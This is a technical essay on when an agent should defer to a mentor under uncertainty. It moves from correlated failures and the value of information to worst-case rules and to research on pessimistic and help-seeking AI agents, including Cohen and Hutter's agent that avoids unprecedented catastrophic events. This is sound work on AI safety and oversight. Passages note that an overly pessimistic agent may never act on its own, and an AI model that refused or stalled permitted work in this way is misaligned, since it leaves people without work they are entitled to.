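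Sources of advice can share errors too. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that intelligence agencies often require two independent ways of detecting an attack, and warns that they may not be fully independent. Suppose each of two detectors gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100. If the false alarms are independent, both detectors give one on the same day about once in 10,000 days. If half of each detector's false alarms come from solar storms that affect both, this happens about once in 200 days. An agent that asks a second physician to confirm a first opinion should allow for the same problem, since the second opinion is useless if the two physicians always make the same mistakes.

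### What one failure reveals about the next

When events share an unknown, the outcome of one should change the agent's estimate for the others. Howard calculated this for nuclear power plants and found that one failure in a group with a low probability of failure can significantly raise the probability of a second. If all the plants have the same unknown rate $\alpha$, then

$$P(\text{second failure}\mid\text{first failure})=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha]}=\bar\alpha+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\alpha)}{\bar\alpha}.$$

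For example, an analyst might be 99 per cent sure that a type of reactor has a yearly accident probability of 1 in 100,000, but see a 1 per cent chance that a flaw makes it 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 50,000. After an accident at one plant, the probability that the type has the flaw rises to about 50 per cent, and the yearly accident probability for each of the other plants rises to about 1 in 2,000. An analyst who was certain that the probability was 1 in 50,000 would attribute the accident to bad luck and change nothing.

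The jump can also be large for ordinary structures. In Li and colleagues' example with an uncertain resistance and load, the average probability of failure was 0.022, with a standard deviation 2.2 times as large. If two such structures shared the same unknown parameters and one failed, the other's probability of failure would rise from 0.022 to about 0.13.

Howard also showed that the probability of a given number of failures among $n$ such plants depends on the first $n$ moments of the distribution for $\alpha$. These are the averages of $\alpha$, $\alpha^2$ and so on up to $\alpha^n$. A decision that depends on whether three safeguards all fail therefore requires the average of $\alpha^3$, which can be very different for two distributions with the same mean.

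Reliability over time works in the same way, with years in place of components. Consider a bridge whose unknown strength stays the same while the floods vary from year to year. If its yearly probability of collapse is known to be 1 per cent, it has a 39 per cent chance of collapsing within 50 years. If it is equally likely to be sound, with no chance of collapse, or weak, with a 2 per cent chance each year, its chance of collapsing within 50 years is 32 per cent. In the second case, if the bridge survives those 50 years, the chance that it is weak falls from 50 to 27 per cent, and its yearly probability of collapse falls to about 0.5 per cent. An agent in charge of it might therefore be right to pay for an inspection when the bridge is new but not 50 years later.

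The two earthquake models described earlier both gave the plant a 1 in 1,000 chance of a strong earthquake in the coming year, but their predictions would differ after one struck the plant. The random model would still give 1 in 1,000 for the following year, while the fault model would give 1 in 100. So the analysts disagree about something they could observe, although with only one strong earthquake a century in the whole region, they would probably have to wait a very long time.

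### Answers the agent can use again

In the earlier example with two agents, the one that knew nothing about the probability could reduce its expected loss by 2.5 by learning the probability, or by 4 by getting a cue about the outcome. These figures don't include the loss from asking. For a single prediction, the cue is more useful. But if the agent makes many predictions with the same unknown probability, it needs to learn the probability only once, while it needs a new cue for each prediction.

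Suppose asking for the probability adds 3 to the agent's loss, asking for a cue adds 5, and the agent never finds out whether its predictions were right. Over $n$ predictions, asking for the probability once reduces the total loss by $2.5n-3$, while asking for a cue for every prediction changes the reduction to $4n-5n=-n$, which means the loss rises by $n$.

| Number of predictions | Net saving from learning the probability | Net saving from buying cues |
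|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 10 | 22 | −10 |

Learning the probability is worth the cost for two or more predictions, but not for one. Cues are never worth it at their current price. If a cue also cost 3, it would save a net 1 per prediction. Cues would then be better than learning the probability for one prediction, equally good for two, and worse for three or more.

An agent that applied the single-decision rule to each prediction separately would compare 2.5 with 3 every time and never ask. Over 100 predictions, it would lose 247 more on average than an agent that asked once at the start.

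The mentor's answer is worth less if the agent can see outcomes, because it can then learn the probability by itself. Knowing the probability in advance still saves 2.5 on the first prediction, but only about 0.8 on each of the next two. Over ten predictions, the total saving is 6.7 instead of 25, which still justifies a cost of 3. But many agents don't get this feedback. A triage program that sends a patient home, for example, may never receive data on what happened next.

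This is a good case for paying attention to epistemic uncertainty. An agent that already knows the probability gains nothing by asking for it, however many predictions it has to make. The National Academies report on nuclear war calls the distinction "not just philosophical". The report recommends considering more research first when a decision is hard because of missing knowledge. If the difficulty comes from a detector's random false alarms, the main remedy is a more reliable or independent detector.

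But the label doesn't show how many decisions an answer would improve. A passenger's email address and the risks of a new blood thinner are both missing facts. The address helps with one passenger, whereas a single conversation with a physician about the drug could help with every patient who takes it. If an answer would reduce the expected loss by $V_t$ in decision $t$, asking once at the start is worthwhile when

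$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}V_t>c.$$

The terms for later decisions are smaller if the answer may go out of date, and zero for decisions the answer doesn't affect. In a stable setting, an agent that collects reusable answers can ask less often over time.

### Estimates that may change later

An agent may also have to consider what it will learn after it acts, as in the earlier case of a plant that may need strengthening once it is finished. For such cases, the National Academies panel on earthquakes advised considering how far the estimate might move rather than how much of today's uncertainty is epistemic. The panel took this advice from a 1995 study by Veneziano.

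The invented earthquake region shows how the two can differ. The fault model gave a 10 per cent chance that the only fault in the region lay under the plant, which would make the yearly probability of a strong earthquake there 1 in 100. If nobody surveys the ground, the analyst will learn where the fault is only when an earthquake happens. Over 50 years there is a 39 per cent chance of at least one in the region, so the plant's estimate has about a 4 per cent chance of rising to 1 in 100. If the government is going to do a survey that is certain to find the fault, that chance is 10 per cent.

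Suppose the law would then require the owner to strengthen the plant, which costs 3 during construction and 50 once the plant is finished. Without the survey, the expected cost of strengthening later is about 2, so the owner should leave the design as it is. With the survey, the expected cost is 5, so the owner should strengthen the plant now. The epistemic uncertainty and the mean hazard are the same in both cases.

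The panel thought that calculating future changes explicitly would require a more sophisticated analysis than it could then recommend, even for critical facilities. It suggested using the differences between the experts' mean hazards as a rough substitute, but admitted that this assumes new evidence will prove one of the present experts right. An agent that used disagreement within an ensemble of networks for the same purpose would have a similar problem, because all the networks may be wrong.

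### Adding up the loss over the whole sequence

The expected-loss rule covers all these cases if the agent applies it to the whole sequence of decisions instead of to each one separately. Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be its actions and $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ the outcomes, and let $d_t$ be 1 if it asks the mentor at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The agent needs a policy, which is a plan for when to ask and what to do after each possible answer or outcome. The best policy minimises

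$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(a_1,\dots,a_n;\,Y_1,\dots,Y_n)+\sum_{t=1}^{n}c_t\,d_t\Big].$$

The formula averages over the joint distribution of the outcomes and the mentor's answers, which gives the probability of every combination of them. That distribution includes the chance that three safeguards fail together, the effect of one accident on the estimate for the next plant, and the number of later decisions an answer would improve. The formula has no separate term for aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

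In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) proved that an accurate joint forecast is enough for a good decision. They measured the error in an agent's forecast by its average Kullback–Leibler divergence $d$ from the best forecast possible with the same data. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an agent that chooses the best action under its own forecast gets an expected reward within $\sqrt{2d}$ of the best achievable. For example, an error of 0.005 reduces the expected reward by at most 0.1.

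Forecasting each outcome accurately on its own is not always enough to make a good decision. Wen and colleagues give the example of a service that recommends two films and wants the user to enjoy at least one. Half of users are almost certain to enjoy film 1 and dislike film 2, and the other half are the reverse. Films 3 and 4 each have a 62 per cent chance of pleasing a random user, compared with 50 per cent for films 1 and 2. A service that considered each film separately would recommend films 3 and 4, and about 13 per cent of users would enjoy neither. If it recommended films 1 and 2, almost everyone would enjoy one of them.

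*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) argues that agents do need to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty to make good decisions, and that they can't do so by predicting one step ahead. But its solution is to predict many outcomes jointly. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance that comes from not knowing the long-run average, and $\tau^2$ the variance of individual outcomes around that average. The mean of the next $T$ outcomes then has a variance of

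$$\sigma^2+\frac{\tau^2}{T}.$$

As $T$ grows, the chance variation averages out and only the epistemic part, $\sigma^2$, is left. An agent with a joint forecast can therefore calculate the split between the two.

An agent that knows only how much of the uncertainty about each event is aleatoric and how much is epistemic can't work out how likely the events are to happen together. Each of the three safeguards has the same aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty whether they share one new design or have three unrelated new designs, but they are four times as likely to all fail if they share a design.

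A defender of the distinction could reply that the easiest way to build a joint forecast is to start with an unknown rate and treat the outcomes as random given that rate. Most of the examples here do this. The seismic committee argued similarly, citing a theorem by de Finetti as a theoretical foundation for the distinction. The National Academies panel answered that the theorem shows how to combine the two kinds of uncertainty, but not how to separate them in practice or use them in a decision.

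Finding the exact best policy is usually impractical because the number of possible sequences grows quickly. Wen and colleagues studied a simpler method for an agent that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The method needs only hypothetical outcomes drawn from the agent's joint forecast, however the agent represents its uncertainty. They proved that the method performs nearly as well as possible when the forecast is accurate.

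An agent could simulate outcomes to decide whether to ask its mentor. For the ten predictions above, it would draw one probability at random, simulate ten outcomes with it, and add up its losses with and without the mentor's answer. Over many repetitions, asking would be better by an average of 22. If the agent instead drew a new probability for every prediction, the answer would seem to help with only one of them, and asking would be worse by 0.5.

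## Worst-case rules and unfamiliar inputs

An agent that compares expected losses has to estimate them itself, and its estimates may be least accurate where it has the least experience. Suppose the triage program was trained only on adults, and a child arrives with a bleeding stomach. The program may still produce a confident figure, such as a 2 per cent chance that the child needs a bed. The expected loss of sending the child home is then 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. By the program's estimates, a physician would send the child home too, so calling one would only add 0.1 for the interruption, and the program doesn't call. If the real chance is 30 per cent, sending the child home has an expected loss of 3, but nothing in the program's calculation shows that its estimate is wrong.

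This is the most serious objection to the expected-loss rule, and researchers have responded to it in two ways. Some have the agent judge each action by the worst model it can't rule out, instead of averaging over models. Others make the agent ask whenever a case is unlike those it has seen before, regardless of its estimates. Under both approaches, what the agent doesn't know can change its decision even when its average prediction stays the same.

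### Judging an action by its worst case

The best-known rule of the first kind is maxmin expected utility, which the economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. The decider keeps a set $\mathcal P$ of probability distributions instead of a single one. It calculates the expected utility of each action under every distribution in the set and judges the action by the lowest figure. It then takes the action whose lowest figure is highest. In terms of losses, it chooses the action that achieves

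$$\min_a\,\max_{p\in\mathcal P}\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[\ell(a,Y)\big].$$

Suppose acting may cause a harm with a loss of 10, while deferring has a total loss of 0.7 whatever the chance of harm.

| Chance of harm | Average loss from acting | Worst-case loss from acting | Averaging rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Act | Act |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.1, with a mean of 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Act | Defer |
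| The same range, averaged into one model | 0.5 | 0.5 | Act | Act |

The agent makes the same prediction in the first two rows, and only the worst-case rule treats them differently. Howard's result that only the mean matters therefore doesn't hold for this rule, and epistemic uncertainty affects the decision.

The third row is a problem for the rule. Here the analyst spread a probability distribution over the range from 0 to 0.1 and averaged it to a single chance of 0.05 before applying the rule. The set then has only one member, so its worst case equals its average. The agent is as ignorant as in the second row and makes the same prediction, but now it acts. Its decision depends on which unknowns the analyst kept as separate members of the set and which were averaged, as it did with percentile limits in the two earthquake models.

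The strongest argument for the rule is the one given earlier for bounds, that an analyst may have no grounds for the weights that averaging requires. But somebody also has to judge where the range begins and ends, and the upper end alone determines the decision. If the analyst sets the upper end at 0.06 instead of 0.1, the worst-case loss is 0.6 and the agent acts.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

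*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that plans for the worst case and can defer to a mentor. The agent has a large collection of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about what the agent will observe and what rewards it will get after any series of actions. It uses Bayes' rule to update each model's weight as evidence comes in.

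At every step, the agent ranks the models by weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight is more than some fraction $\beta$. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with $\beta=0.95$ "95% pessimistic". The value $V_\nu^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ in a model $\nu$ is its expected future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with later rewards counting for less. The agent judges each policy by its lowest value in any of the models it has kept, and it prefers the policy

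$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\,\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $\mathcal M^\beta$ is the set of models it has kept.

Suppose four models have weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03. A familiar plan has a value of 0.6 in all of them. A new plan has a value of 0.9 in the first two and 0.1 in the others, for a weighted average of 0.78. An averaging agent would try the new plan. So would the pessimistic agent with $\beta=0.8$, because it keeps only the first two models. With $\beta=0.95$, it keeps three models, values the new plan at 0.1 and stays with the familiar one.

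Such an agent seldom tries anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it better strategies. Let $Y$ be the value of the agent's preferred policy in the worst model it has kept. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model at random according to the weights. In the same way, it draws one hypothesis about how the mentor behaves. It then calculates the value $X$ of letting that mentor act in that world. Finally, it draws a positive random number $Z$, for example from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2. The agent defers if

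$$X>Y+Z\quad\text{or}\quad Y=0.$$

If $X$ is 0.9 and $Y$ is 0.6, the agent defers when $Z$ is below 0.3, which happens 15 per cent of the time. The agent also defers when $Y=0$, which means that every policy it could follow might earn nothing. Like the expected-loss rule, this rule compares the agent with the mentor, and it has no separate term for epistemic uncertainty. That uncertainty affects the decision through $Y$, which is lower when the plausible models disagree about what the agent's plans would achieve.

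Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the long run, this agent's policy is at least as good as the mentor's and the probability that it defers falls to zero. They also proved a safety result: for a wide class of events that have never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to make them happen. The designers don't have to list the events or know how to describe them.

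The proof of the safety result depends on the models in the collection. For any such event, the collection includes a copy of the true world in which all rewards stop forever once the event happens. Until then, the copy fits the evidence exactly as well as the truth does, so the agent can't rule it out. As long as the agent keeps the copy, any plan that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either chooses another plan or defers. If $w_E$ is the copy's weight at the start, the probability that this protection lasts for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

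$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If $w_E$ is 1 in 1,000, the bound is negative at $\beta=0.95$, so it guarantees nothing. With the same $w_E$, a bound of 99 per cent requires $\beta=0.99999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take all the actions for an initial period, since the evidence from that period would raise the weight of the true model and its copies.

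All three results assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses the agent considers. The performance results also give no rate of convergence, so the agent may take a very long time to match its mentor. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody could run the agent as described except with a very simple collection of models.

### What a wide model class costs

The pessimistic agent depends on its model class in the same way as the simple worst-case rule does. If a designer replaced the four models in the example with a single model that predicts the average of their predictions, the agent would value the new plan at 0.78 and try it, however high $\beta$ was.

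Supporters of worst-case rules can answer that a designer who is unsure which models to include should include more of them. Adding a model to the set can raise the worst-case loss from acting but never lower it. If deferring has a fixed loss, an agent whose set is too wide will therefore err only by asking too often. That is the better mistake when an unnecessary question wastes a minute and a missed one could kill somebody.

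The worst-case rule can still lead to large losses. In the example with a chance of harm between 0 and 0.1, deferring is better than acting only if the real chance is above 0.07. If it is 0.1, the rule saves 0.3 per decision. If it is 0.05, the rule loses 0.2 per decision, or 200 over 1,000 decisions, which is equal to the loss from 20 cases of harm. If the class of models is wide enough, every action could lead to disaster in some model, and the agent never acts on its own. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism of this kind did more harm than good.

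The answer also assumes that widening the class of models doesn't change the loss from deferring. Suppose the designer adds a model in which the mentor misreads the case and causes harm 20 per cent of the time. The worst-case loss from deferring is then at least 2, compared with 1 for acting, so the agent stops asking. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this because it judges the mentor by a randomly drawn model instead of the worst one. That is reasonable if the mentor is known to be safe, but it makes the agent's caution depend partly on trusting the mentor more than itself.

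An averaging agent can also be cautious if the possible loss is large enough. In the same example, if harm had a loss of 20 instead of 10, the average loss from acting would be 1.0 and the averaging rule would defer. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent built on this principle. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that a reward of $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes that an unfamiliar plan could improve its rewards only slightly but might bring a reward of $-L$.

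The agent follows the plan with the highest average value, and it hands control to a mentor whenever that value is −1 or below. If $L$ is 1,000 and the plan would otherwise earn the maximum reward of 1, the agent defers once it estimates about a 0.2 per cent chance of getting −1,000 from then on. It also defers at random times, less often as it learns. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent does about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps, and that simple unprecedented events can happen only while a mentor is in control.

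Ebtekar and Cohen contrast their approach with maxmin rules because their agent handles ignorance about new situations through ordinary Bayesian averaging. Merging the agent's models into one average would change nothing, so it avoids the problem in the third row of the table. It does depend on its prior, which must give disaster some probability in any situation that differs from the past. They use a universal prior, which covers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones, but no computer can calculate it exactly. A triage program with an ordinary prior might give a child the same 2 per cent chance of needing a bed, and a large $L$ wouldn't help if the program gave a large loss no probability.

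### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, designed an agent that doesn't estimate losses. At each step it sees an input, such as a description of a patient, and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning irreversible harm, and the agent aims to maximize the product of these chances. It never observes the chances and learns only what the mentor did in the cases it asked about.

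The agent can use those answers only if they carry over to similar cases. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ on input $x$, and let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action. Plaut and colleagues assume that for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for some constant $L$. They call this local generalization. It means that copying what the mentor did in a nearby case is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in this one.

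Local generalization alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks in a shrinking share of cases will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. In the proof, they divide the inputs into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. The agent has to guess in every section it hasn't asked about, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

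They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn from examples. The agent keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of this class. At random steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. At all other steps, it picks a policy according to the weights and considers the action that policy recommends. It then searches its past questions for the most similar case in which the mentor took that action. If even that case is too different from the present one, the agent asks the mentor.

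Whether the program should ask therefore depends on the action it is about to take as well as on whether the input is new. To send a patient home without asking, it must have seen the physician send a similar patient home, even if it has seen the physician admit many similar patients.

With $n$ features describing each input, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe over $T$ steps, compared with the mentor's, shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$. The share of steps on which it asks shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. Both go to zero, but slowly unless there are very few features. If one ignores constants and logarithms, the bounds after a million steps are:

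| Features | Extra risk of catastrophe | Share of steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

These are worst-case upper limits, and an agent may do much better in practice. Still, they mean the theorem offers little reassurance about a system that reads images or long documents, unless someone finds a way to describe its inputs with a few numbers.

In the 2024 model, an action affects only the present step. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect later steps, sometimes permanently. In the paper's example, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, an agent can't tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. With a mentor and local generalization, the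 agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the agent asks for help less and less often.

Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. They point out that most earlier work with mentors, including Cohen and Hutter's, measures only how well the agent does from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, an agent that has already ruined everything can count as successful, because no action matters afterwards.

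Because these agents don't estimate losses, a badly wrong estimate like the 2 per cent for the child can't mislead them, but they ask about a harmless unfamiliar case as readily as a dangerous one. The guarantees in both papers also assume that the mentor's action is a fixed function of the same input the agent sees, so the mentor has no side information. That assumption is false for the bleeding patients. Two patients with identical values for the nine variables are at distance zero, so an agent that had asked about the first could go ahead with the second without asking, although the second might be the one on blood thinners.

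### Combining novelty with risk

An agent can also defer when it estimates that a familiar case is risky, and whenever a case is unfamiliar. An early example is ThriftyDAgger, a method for training robots under human supervision, which Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) tested on simulated and real robots. The robot hands control to a human if its situation is novel or risky. It measures novelty by how much several policies, trained on different samples of the human's demonstrations, disagree about what to do. It measures risk as the estimated probability that it will fail to complete the task.

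In a novel situation, the robot asks the supervisor for help without consulting the risk estimate, because Hoque and colleagues think the estimate is reliable only near the situations the robot trained on. In familiar situations, the robot uses the risk estimate to decide whether to ask. This catches difficult moments that aren't new, such as moving a utensil close to somebody's mouth. The supervisor sets how often the robot may ask, and the robot calculates the novelty and risk thresholds from that.

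In one test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Hoque and colleagues compared the full method with versions that each used only one trigger and with a method in which the human watches constantly and decides when to step in.

| Trigger | Successes alone, out of 100 | Successes with help available, out of 20 | Human actions per training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
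| Novelty or risk | 73 | 20 | 43.6 |
| Risk only | 49 | 12 | 35.1 |
| Novelty only | 49 | 18 | 7.8 |
| Human decides | 57 | 20 | 20.3 |

The robot did best with both triggers, but it also received the most human help during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the triggers. The results with help available are more relevant to deferral. The robot that asked only when it estimated a high risk failed 8 times out of 20, as we would expect if the objection to relying on the agent's own estimates is right. The robot that asked only when it detected novelty failed twice.

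### Which score works best as a trigger

More recent experiments have compared scores meant to capture epistemic uncertainty with scores based on the spread of the agent's prediction. The robot study by Keller and colleagues is the closest to real deferral, because the supervisor, a stronger policy that took over the referred cases, could also fail. The robot performed ten simulated household tasks, and the supervisor succeeded about 80 per cent of the time.

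Keller and colleagues ranked the starting situations by each score and referred the highest-ranked ones. In the table, 0 means the score did no better than referring at random, and 1 means it matched the best result possible with hindsight.

| Score | Across all tasks | Within a single task |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training demonstrations (two versions) | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Disagreement between two policies (four versions) | 0.20 to 0.48 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
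| Entropy of one policy's outputs (three versions) | −0.13 to 0.29 | −0.10 to 0.06 |
| Number of demonstrations for the task | 0.52 | 0 |

The epistemic scores mostly did better than the entropy scores across tasks, but counting the robot's demonstrations for each task worked as well as any of them. The robot had started with demonstrations for only three of the ten tasks and almost always failed the other seven, so any score that separated trained from untrained tasks did well. Within a task, where the count is the same for every situation, no score was much better than chance.

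The poor results for entropy also aren't evidence against comparing expected losses. The entropy over a robot's actions can be high when the robot is unlikely to fail, as with the cup it can lift by either the handle or the rim. An expected-loss rule would use the probability of failure, which none of these scores estimates.

Keller and colleagues then changed the situations within each task, for instance by dimming the lights, rewording the instruction or blacking out the camera on the robot's wrist. They used a supervisor trained on the same kinds of changes. The better distance score now reached 0.46 within a task, and disagreement between two policies reached 0.40. The gains came from changes that worsened the robot's performance but that the supervisor could handle. With the wrist camera blacked out, for example, the robot never succeeded, while the supervisor succeeded half the time.

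Other unfamiliar inputs gave no reason to refer. Mild image noise raised some distance scores without making the robot fail more often. Moving the camera hurt both policies about equally. When something hid most of the target object, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the robot. Keller and colleagues sum up part of this as "Unfamiliarity is not harm". Novelty is evidence that the agent's loss may be high, but not that the mentor's would be lower.

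They also warn about a common way of testing uncertainty scores, in which a system refuses its most uncertain cases and researchers measure its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a program faces 100 cases. It gets 80 easy ones right, along with 5 of 10 fair coin tosses and 5 of 10 unfamiliar cases. Refusing either the coin tosses or the unfamiliar cases raises its accuracy on the cases it answers from 90 to 94 per cent. The test therefore can't show whether a score detects chance or missing knowledge.

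The results differ once a mentor answers the refused cases. If the mentor knows all about the unfamiliar cases but can't predict the tosses, referring the unfamiliar cases would raise the number of correct answers from 90 to 95, and referring the tosses would leave it at 90. If the mentor saw the coins land but knows nothing about the unfamiliar cases, the results would be reversed. A rejection test gives no information about which mentor the program has.

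Many benchmarks use a different uncertainty score for each task. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested a range of methods for estimating uncertainty on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They used total uncertainty, where a method provided it, to decide which photographs to refuse, and a single ordinary network was highly competitive with the more elaborate methods. They used epistemic uncertainty to recognise photographs from a different source, and there ensembles and several other methods clearly beat the single network. Methods that train one network to output a second-order distribution directly did badly on both tasks.

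This is consistent with using total uncertainty to find likely mistakes and epistemic uncertainty to find unfamiliar inputs. However, Hofman and colleagues followed common practice and chose the scores in advance, so the two tests don't show how total and epistemic uncertainty would compare on the same task. Neither test included a mentor.

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, compared two uncertainty scores on one medical task. A network marked which pixels in a photograph of the retina belonged to blood vessels, and a rule chose which pixels to leave for a human. The epistemic score was the mutual information across 30 runs of the network, each with some units randomly switched off. The other score was the variance of the predictions across six flips or rotations of the image. Earlier papers that Maganti cites use such transformations to estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

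The transformation score was better at finding mistakes in Maganti's tests. It ranked an incorrect pixel as more uncertain than a correct one 88 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the epistemic score. Deferring the most uncertain quarter of each image cut the error rate on the remaining pixels by 80 per cent with the transformation score and 42 per cent with the epistemic score. The gap in ranking may be smaller, because another of Maganti's tables lists 84 per cent for the epistemic score, rather than 72, with the same number of runs.

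Maganti also improved the epistemic score by taking the prediction itself into account. If $u$ is the uncertainty score and $p$ the predicted probability that a pixel is part of a vessel, the adjusted score is

$$s=u\,\big(1-2\,\lvert p-\tfrac12\rvert\big),$$

which is highest when $p$ is near one half. With one fixed threshold for all images, the epistemic score alone reduced the error rate by 27 per cent while deferring a third of the pixels. The adjusted score reduced it by 49 per cent while deferring only 11 per cent. A pixel with $p$ near one half is one where a small change in the estimate would change the answer, so the adjustment brings in part of what the value of information measures.

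Maganti's study has no direct result for total entropy as a trigger. Because it is a rejection test, part of the success may come from finding pixels that are ambiguous to everyone. In its test on unfamiliar inputs, which were images with a little noise and blur, deferring a share of the pixels reduced the error rate by only 8 per cent, compared with 46 per cent on clean images. So the uncertainty score can become unreliable in the same cases as the prediction.

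The stakes can matter as much as the kind of uncertainty. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, studied a program that grades photographs for diabetic eye disease, where missing a severe case can lead to blindness and a false alarm only leads to another examination. They divided mutual information into a contribution from each grade. If the program's predicted probability of grade $k$ has mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ across its plausible parameters, that grade contributes about

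$$C_k=\frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\mu_k}.$$

Mutual information may be the same whether a program is uncertain between two mild grades or between a mild and a severe grade, but only in the second case might it miss a patient who needs treatment. When Toure and Stephens deferred cases by the severe grades' contributions to mutual information, their measure of missed severe cases was 35 per cent lower than when they deferred by total mutual information. Both scores are epistemic, so the improvement came from taking the loss into account.

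None of these scores detects a mistake when the agent is confident and the input doesn't look unusual to it. In Maganti's images, the network sometimes mistook bright reflections for vessels, and neither uncertainty score reliably flagged these errors. The agents designed by Ebtekar and Cohen and by Plaut and colleagues partly address this problem by also consulting the mentor at random, even when they see no reason to ask.
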